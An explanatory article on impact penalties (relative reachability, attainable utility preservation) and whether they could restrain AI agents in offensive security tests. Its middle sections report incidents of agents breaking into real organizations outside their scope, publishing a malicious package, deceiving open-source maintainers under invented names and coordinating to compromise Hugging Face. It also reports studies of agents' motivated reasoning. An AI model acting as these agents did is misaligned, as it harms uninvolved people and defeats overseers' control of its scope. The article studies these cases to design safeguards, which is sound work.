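# Impact Penalties and AI Agents in Offensive Security Tasks

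## Offensive security tests and the idea of an impact penalty

Impact regularization is a family of methods for making an AI agent reach its goal without changing the rest of the world more than the goal requires. The designer subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward, and the penalty grows with the amount of change the agent causes. Researchers proposed most of these methods between 2016 and 2020. Those who wrote the early proposals had cleaning robots and hypothetical superintelligent machines in mind, and the experiments ran in small grid-shaped game worlds. AI agents now also do offensive security work, where the job is to break into a computer system, and some have gone well beyond what they were assigned to do.

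It is hard to say whether an impact penalty can help in offensive security tests, because the assigned task is itself a large change. An agent that succeeds gains access that the target's defences were meant to prevent. A penalty on all large changes discourages the assigned break-in, and a penalty weak enough to allow the break-in may also allow actions that go beyond the assignment.

### Agents and the tests they take

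A language model by itself produces text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, surrounding software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by Inside Privacy, similarly describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to do real tasks. In security work, the tools are typically a command line and a network connection.

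The standard offensive security test is the capture-the-flag exercise. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes the setup used at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Evaluators hide a string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent connects to the server and scores by exploiting its weaknesses to find and return the flag. A program can grade the attempt by checking whether the returned string matches the flag. This result is all or nothing, so evaluators often add checkpoints or read the logs to see how far the agent got. Ghanem also finds most of these tests unrealistic, because they tend to use a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, and almost none include the monitoring that a real defender would have.

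Cyber ranges are meant to fix this. A cyber range is a simulated network built for security exercises, with separate segments, several operating systems and sometimes working defences, and success can mean causing some effect on the network as well as finding a string. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, used two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Agents have since improved quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke through AISI's hardest range in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a way in.

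Developers run these tests with some safeguards off. Public versions of the models come with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous use, and testing a model that these filters keep blocking reveals little about what it could do. OpenAI (2026) leaves out its production classifiers to estimate the most a model is capable of. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with the classifiers disabled and open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have the internet too. An impact penalty would, in principle, be part of the reward that shapes the agent's behaviour, so switching off a classifier would not remove it.

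Every such test has a scope, meaning the systems, people and methods that the evaluators have authorized the agent to act on or use. Action outside the scope is overreach, even if nobody wrote the scope down. Evaluators often leave the scope open. Anthropic prescribes no method in its capture-the-flag tests, and in the runs it reported on, the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. Still, nobody had authorized the models to enter the systems of uninvolved companies, as they did in those runs and in the test that OpenAI reported on in July 2026. Nor had anyone authorized the agents in AISI's tests that month to try to slip malicious code into a public software project and to deceive real people in the process.

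### What a reward leaves out

The literature on impact penalties uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is a full description of the world at one moment. An action is something the agent can do, and it moves the world into another state, perhaps with some randomness. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step under a rule the designer has chosen. In a capture-the-flag test, the state could be the contents of every machine on the network, an action could be a single command, and the reward could be 1 for returning the flag and 0 for everything else.

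Later rewards count for less. If the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, a reward k steps ahead is worth $\gamma^k$ times its full value now. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.59 when it is five steps away and about 0.48 when it is seven. The agent will therefore sacrifice other things to avoid delay. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Impact Regularization* gives the example of an agent rewarded for crossing a room, whose best policy is to sprint regardless of what it breaks on the way.

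*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made this problem a research topic, using a similar case. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but the room also has sockets to short-circuit and walls to scrape, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. A reward that covers only one aspect of the world gives the rest a value of exactly zero, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify a great deal of damage.

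Impact penalties were first proposed because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, and this reason applies fairly well to security. An evaluator can forbid an agent to touch a particular server, but can't list every server, account, code repository and person that an agent with a network connection might find useful. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), one of the founding papers, gives a related example, in which an agent should remove a computer virus without deleting files needlessly. That agent is a defender repairing a system, though, whereas an intruder's task leaves the target less well protected, at least from the owner's point of view.

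### The template

Nearly all the proposals share one form. At each step t the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and lands in state $s_{t+1}$. In place of the plain task reward r it receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline against which the results of the agent's actions are compared. It might be the world's starting state or the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent an explicit "do nothing" action, equivalent to switching it off for one step. The function d, the measure of change, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task. Papers use different letters for this weight, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses λ.

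Krakovna and colleagues prefer an impact penalty to a fixed prohibition, though a prohibition would be simpler. To explain why, they compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. Under a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs, because there is no other way to make an omelette, but avoid breaking the vase, because that would save it only a little time.

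Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short way past the vase takes five steps and the detour takes seven. With γ at 0.9, the agent gains about 0.11 by breaking the vase. Suppose also that making an omelette earns a reward of 1, and that the impact measure assigns 0.2 each to breaking the vase and breaking the eggs, with each penalty applied once. The agent spares the vase if 0.2λ is more than 0.11, and it still makes the omelette if 0.2λ is less than 1. Any weight λ between roughly 0.6 and 5 therefore gives the behaviour people want. With a lower weight the agent breaks the vase, and with a higher one it doesn't make the omelette.

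The scheme works only if that interval exists. The template doesn't separately specify which changes the task required, so it distinguishes intended changes from side effects only by how much reward each one brings.

### From side effects to two measures

Amodei and colleagues called the idea an "impact regularizer" and proposed it as a research direction, while acknowledging its difficulties. Their most naive version penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial one. They rejected it because the agent would resist every change in its surroundings, including changes that other people make. They also noted that the penalty depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan is constant under one description and constantly changing under another.

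"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to pour it out. The same concern applies in security to an agent that holds a stolen administrator password. But the existing measures of influence did not suit this purpose. The best-known one, empowerment, measures how precisely an agent can control its future, so a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

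Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a very powerful AI with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips. They wanted it to make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it would have been had nobody turned the AI on. Every action has endless physical consequences, so they needed a way to ignore the trivial ones. One of their suggestions was to describe the world by millions or billions of different quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalize the AI for changing the probabilities of their values. An AI taking over the planet could hardly avoid disturbing some of these quantities, but an AI could probably break into one company without doing so. A measure designed to detect world conquest may therefore be close to zero for the kind of overreach that has actually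 occurred, although this is an inference from the definition and nobody has measured it.

The same paper contains the main early warning about choosing the penalty's weight. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein object that the AI may go straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour, with nothing in between. A safe setting may not even exist, because the mere fact that the AI did something visible can have wide consequences. Turner and colleagues later reported more encouraging results from their grid worlds, where lowering the weight until the agent became effective seemed to work. But a grid world with one crate is an easy test, and the objection was about settings where useful work and large impact come together, as they do in intrusion.

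Two measures of change dominated later work. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder it is to reach other states of the world than it would have been under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, measures any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues had a somewhat different motive. They expected designers to get the reward wrong and correct it later, and they wanted an agent that would not meanwhile destroy whatever the corrected reward required. Most of the posts that LessWrong lists under the topic date from 2018 to 2020, with fewer after that. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the field and adds to the baseline and measure a component that the template leaves implicit: a model of the world good enough for the agent to predict what its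 actions will do.

### What would count as useful

No published experiment appears to have applied an impact penalty to an intrusion agent. Any judgement therefore has to come from applying the penalties' definitions to what agents are known to have done, which is weaker evidence than a test. This reasoning would favour a penalty only if the penalty were high for the documented overreach and low for the assigned intrusion, and if a real agent could compute it.

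To deter overreach, the measure has to assign more change to the overreach than to the assigned task. An agent may be able to earn the same reward by a route inside its scope or by one outside it, and the outside route may be quicker or the only one the agent finds. If the measure assigns the outside route no more change than the inside route, no value of λ helps, because raising λ makes the assigned work unattractive at least as fast as the overreach. It is not obvious that a measure would rank the overreach higher. The agents in OpenAI's account got their test solutions by copying them out of somebody's database, which alters very little in itself, whereas the exercise they had been set was to exploit vulnerable software.

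The penalty must also be computable, which is a demanding condition. Relative reachability, as originally defined, averages over every possible state of the environment. That is feasible in a grid world, but a cyber range has many files, and a single one-kilobyte file can have $2^{8192}$ different contents, so any usable version would have to approximate the average.

An impact penalty would also have to rely on the agent's own understanding of its situation. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, for instance, the AI estimates the penalty. In the cases Anthropic reported, the models mostly mistook real companies' systems for parts of a simulation. An agent with that belief would estimate the impact of attacking a simulated company, and could get a low figure even if its calculation was correct.

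## What agents did beyond their assigned tasks

In July 2026 three organizations found that agents in their offensive security tests had acted against outsiders. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records, where it found three more incidents. On 28 July AISI's security staff stopped an agent that was still running. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got onto it. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

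### Real companies taken for parts of an exercise

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest in April. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Neither company noticed until the review.

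In one exercise, the name Irregular chose for its fictional target company matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and broke into that instead. It obtained credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. Anthropic considers this the most serious effect it found.

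In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a fictional company by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install code. To get the email address it needed for a PyPI account, it looked for a phone number and tried unsuccessfully to raise the money to pay for one. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's scanner that checks new packages for malware. The model obtained credentials from that company, which it had not known existed when it published the package, and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

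In the last incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application.

All three models saw signs that their targets were real, but they responded differently. In each of its four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on every time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the genuine authorities that vouched for its connections and took the date, 2026, as proof of staging. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors.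 The research model noticed that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

The newest model, a research model, was the only one to stop, and it did so after scanning thousands of machines and breaking into one. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with progress but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and saw different evidence, and two of the three results rest on a single run. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which draws on the developers' incident accounts, treats every statement taken from them as preliminary.

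Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train a model to act as its developers intend. This fairly describes how each run began, since the models had been told to attack and a good exercise has realistic targets. It is less convincing for the Opus 4.7 runs once the model had identified the company as real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 behaved less than ideally in going to such lengths to publish its package, whatever the model believed.

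### An open-source project on the open internet

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and it told them nothing false about their internet access. Out-Law, a legal news service, cites AISI's technical report as saying that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

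Ten of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These rates don't measure how often the behaviour arises independently, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

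In a blog post about the technical report, software developer Willison (2026) reproduces its 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious run. The agent searched the public internet for keywords related to its exercise and found an unrelated open-source project, which it apparently took for part of the range. It proposed a code change that contained malware. It then researched the project's two maintainers, who would have to approve the change, and emailed them both under invented names. A second account posed as a separate reviewer and endorsed the change. The agent also posted text meant to make AI coding tools run its code. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, and the second account vouched for the code.

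A maintainer refused the change. Someone else, who suspected malware, ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent then briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, but says the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people's caution rather than a technical barrier. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

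The agents crossed a boundary that existed only in the evaluators' understanding of the exercise. They did not try to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its other systems, and had no need to.

### Agents that broke out of isolation

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, was much larger. The agents that attacked the company were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and return a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions explicitly restricted the agent to the intended vulnerability and stated that it would fail if it took another approach. Part of the scope was therefore written down, unlike in the Anthropic and AISI cases.

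OpenAI also meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. The one exception was a shared internal service from which they could install software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on this service in May, and agents gained administrator control of it in late June. On 4 July, the volume of their activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At that point, its incident leaders had not realized that the agents were communicating.

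Within a day or so the agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt service and reached the internet through it. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents were on the board, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the research model as trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

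Between 10 and 13 July the agents collected exposed user credentials and then gained access to Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production workers, which are the machines that process users' datasets, took full control of at least one underlying server, and obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories, gathered credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform, and copied private data, some of it into public repositories. In one private repository they modified the code and opened a draft change, but nobody merged it and it never reached production.

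The agents took over a security test application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for the attack. On another service, which OpenAI does not name, they used somebody's account for storage. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and had full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. That day, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access. During the later clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

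All this brought the agents no benefit in the test. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's initial disclosure described agents trying to find ExploitGym solutions and cheat. According to the August account, most agents already had the correct flag, but after reading about the benchmark online, they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. An agent that weighs an impact penalty against reward has to use the reward it expects, and in this case the expectation was wrong.

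### Other reported cases

Some overreach stays inside the exercise network, where it may not look like overreach. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 attack cyber ranges that included a military training scenario. The agents began with access to their own attack machine and a few outward-facing addresses, and had to discover the rest of the network. In a scenario with 15 machines in its initial layout, they took control of 16, a count that included the simulated adversary's machines outside that layout. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lists "scope expansion" and retrieving published solutions among the unplanned behaviours observed. An agent that has to explore to succeed will not always be able to tell from the network alone where the exercise ends.

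*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to its own incident, points to further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude models acting on real websites in unintended ways, mostly by getting around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Not all of these actions took place in security tests, so they are evidence about overreach in general more than about intrusion agents.

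### Hard and impossible tasks

In many of these runs, the agent's task was blocked. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and Anthropic's research model couldn't reach its own. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the intended scope.

The connection is clearest in the Hugging Face incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 of them. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible to solve as intended, since Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. In their account, an agent that could find no legitimate solution looked for other versions of the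 software or for instructions online, which led it to the package service, where it came across the other agents.

The pattern began outside security testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, although it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to get online by attacking the package service, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the service asking whether anyone had it.

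The reward template suggests why a blocked task is dangerous. While an agent has a workable route inside its scope, a route outside has to offer something extra, such as speed. Once the inside route is closed, stopping brings no reward, so any chance of success outside is better. If the flag is worth 1 and an agent has a one-in-fifty chance of getting it by leaving its scope, the expected value under the plain reward is 0.02 for leaving and 0 for stopping. This is reasoning from the template, and a language-model agent may not weigh its options this way. But it fits OpenAI's observations that its agents rarely gave up and that those that spent the most effort on reasoning drove most of the incident.

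Blocked tasks explain only part of this behaviour. AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Simulated tests of several models have since confirmed that agents don't all react the same way to the same obstacle.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target and an opening summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The figure was 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

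When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mainly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5's figure of zero may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like it could overreach more often where it is easier.

### What the agents recognized

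Whether the agents knew they were outside their scope matters for judging them and for any safeguard that relies on the agent's own view of its situation. The evidence of what they knew comes mainly from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines their behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the Hugging Face incident realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined it because they expected it to help the shared effort. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the activity "arguably unauthorized" but put the goal above that concern. Another agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted that its task concerned a test target and no outside company, and it paused. A message then arrived from a different agent with the word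 GO and a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent treated this as authorization.

Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes several that read the board, described the activity as unethical or as plain hacking, and left. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system. A few objecting agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This complicates measuring overreach by the amount of change, because these agents made destructive changes to restrain the activity.

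The AISI incident is harder to interpret because Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, and AISI could not say at first how far the model believed this. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by returning to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers added to the summary between one and 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue the task, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

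When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. The researchers then added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also attacked in many cases where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, and it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

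Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training that favours task completion causes it, but they lack the information about training needed to know whether it does.

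These experiments are evidence against the simple explanation that the agent acts on an honest mistake about its target. A model can answer correctly when asked about harm and still act as if the answer were different. An impact estimate obtained by questioning the model could fail in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

Anthropic's and AISI's published rates aren't comparable. Anthropic reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, and AISI reported them in ten of 122, about one in 12. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total includes every reviewed run in which a model might have got online. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, and its total comes from a single evaluation with open internet access. For these reasons, the rates would differ greatly even if the models behaved identically.

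A rate is even less meaningful for the Hugging Face incident. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board. The 700 also shared discoveries and gave each other assignments, so their actions were not independent and in some respects make up a single event.

Wijk and colleagues also had limited means of checking what they found. They had six days on site, looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, and could not run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to help them get through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they found errors in its analysis.

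The models ran under unusual conditions throughout, without classifiers and often on tasks chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. In the simulated tests, models may also notice that they are in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the tests may instead understate misbehaviour by the newer Claude models, which may have behaved well because they suspected a test of alignment.

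None of this casts doubt on whether the incidents happened. They show that current agents can overreach in these ways and what the results look like, but not how often it happens.

### Five kinds of effect

Sorting the incidents by what changed is useful because an impact penalty responds to changes in the world. "Access gained" means an agent could enter or control something that had been closed to it. "Information disclosed" means data reached an agent or the public. "Service disrupted" covers systems that stopped working for their users. "Material left behind" includes accounts, code and messages that remained after the agent had moved on. "People deceived" also includes failed attempts, such as the AISI incident, in which the maintainers did not believe the agent's story.

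The categories overlap. A stolen password is disclosed information that also gives access, and the PyPI package was left-behind material that produced both.

An assigned intrusion normally has effects of the first two kinds, since the agent has to get in and bring back the flag. In those categories, the overreach differs from the task mainly in whose system was affected. Disruption, leftovers and deception are less often part of the assignment and less evenly spread across the incidents. The only reported outage affected OpenAI's own package service, before the attack on Hugging Face, and sustained deception of outsiders appears only in the AISI incident.

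| Effect | The three Anthropic incidents | The AISI incident | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Systems of three organizations | Brief access to an outsider's isolated test environment | 41 Hugging Face production workers and a connected cluster; a customer's application on Modal; an account on another service; OpenAI's package service and a research cluster |
| Information disclosed | Credentials; a database with several hundred rows of production data | None reported | Production credentials; four private code repositories; private data, some of it copied to public repositories |
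| Service disrupted | None reported | None reported | Outage of OpenAI's package service on 4 July |
| Material left behind | A malicious package, public for about an hour and run on 15 real systems | A malicious code change that the maintainer refused; accounts, messages and instructions aimed at other AI tools | 22 administrator accounts; messages between agents; key material that later agents reused |
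| People deceived | None reported | Attempts on two maintainers under invented names; a false independent review | None reported; one agent proposed emailing a dataset owner and another rejected the idea |

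## Relative reachability: penalizing lost options

Relative reachability developed from a simpler test of harm, which checks whether the agent can still return to its starting state. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found two faults in that test. Other people's actions can also make the starting state unreachable, which gives the agent a reason to stop them. The test is also all-or-nothing, so once an agent has broken one vase and can't return to the start, breaking another ninety-nine adds no penalty.

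The second fault would matter a great deal for an intruder, because a break-in usually leaves something permanent behind, even if it's only a log entry that the agent can't erase. Under a yes-or-no test, the assigned task would already incur the full penalty, so any later damage would add nothing to it.

### The definition

The first step is to measure how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another, y. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps this takes under a way of acting π. The reachability of y from x is

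$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The definition assumes that the agent takes the best route to y, and the expectation averages over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is separate from the one applied to reward. The agent's present state has reachability 1, more distant states have less, and a state it can never reach has 0. In the undiscounted version, the limit as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, distance doesn't matter and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. R also equals the value of a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching y, so ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can compute it.

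The second step is to calculate the reachability of every state y twice, once from the actual state $s_t$ and once from the baseline state $s'_t$, and to subtract. If y has become easier to reach, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. The third step averages the results over the set S of all states:

$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y),\,0\big)$$

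The first version of the paper used a sum, and a later revision used the average, which keeps the penalty between 0 and 1.

There are two reasons to count only decreases in reachability. First, when an agent's task is to rescue a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt, the rescue keeps states reachable that would otherwise have been lost. A measure that counted every difference would penalize the rescue much as it penalizes breaking a vase. Second, if gains could cancel losses, an agent could make up for a broken vase by opening up options elsewhere.

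For example, a robot can stand on the left or right of a room containing one vase, which is either intact or broken, so there are four states. Crossing the room or breaking the vase from either side takes one step. In the baseline, the robot is on the left and the vase is intact, so all four states are reachable. Once the vase is broken, only two are reachable, and the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, the calculation is as follows.

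| State | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the break | Loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, vase intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, so the penalty is 1.9/4, or about 0.48. If the robot had only crossed the room, the penalty would have been about 0.05. If it could mend the vase in five steps, the penalty for breaking it would be about 0.19 at first and zero after the repair. The undiscounted penalty is zero in both of these cases, because the robot can return to the starting state.

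Krakovna and colleagues use a similar example with two vases to show that the penalty accumulates. The penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase and, by the same formula, 3/4 for breaking both. This only partly corrects the yes-or-no fault. The undiscounted penalty for breaking k separate vases is $1-2^{-k}$, so each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. An intruder whose assignment requires a permanent change would therefore incur a smaller penalty for additional damage than for the assigned damage, at least when all states count equally.

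Krakovna and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's loss in reachability by a weight $w_y$ that reflects how much people value being able to reach that state, and learning the weights from human feedback. If the weights add up to 1, they replace the factor 1/|S|. In the example, giving each intact-vase state a weight of 0.4 and each broken-vase state a weight of 0.1 raises the undiscounted penalty from 0.5 to 0.8.

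Human values also enter the measure through the description of the states. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people care about. She preferred the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about. Nobody can put every air molecule in a room back in its place, so a description that included the molecules would make every action irreversible. Similarly, if the description of a server includes a log that the agent can't erase, every logged command makes all the states without that entry unreachable.

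### Experiments and scaling

Krakovna and colleagues tested the undiscounted measure in three grid worlds. In the first, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses one point per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A route two moves longer leaves the box movable. The designers' score, hidden from the agent, deducts ten points for a stuck box, so the long route scores 43 and the short one 35.

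The other two worlds have a conveyor belt. In one, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it falls. In the other, the belt carries sushi that a person is going to eat, and the agent should leave it alone.

The researchers compared relative reachability with two older penalties. The distance penalty adds up differences in the agent's position and in the object's position. The reset penalty measures how hard it is to return to the starting state. They tried relative reachability and the distance penalty with two baselines, the starting state and the state that inaction would have produced.

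| Measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

In the box world, the agent took the long route under relative reachability at penalty weights from 0.05 to 2, while the other penalties failed at every weight. The reset penalty failed because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can never restore the starting state. The penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

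These results show that the definition does what its designers intended. They are weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere, because the researchers built both conveyor-belt worlds to illustrate properties they wanted a measure to have and computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment.

Relative reachability is hard to scale mainly because the agent needs the reachability between every pair of states, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) cites this difficulty and uses AUP for its experiments in SafeLife, a game with billions of states.

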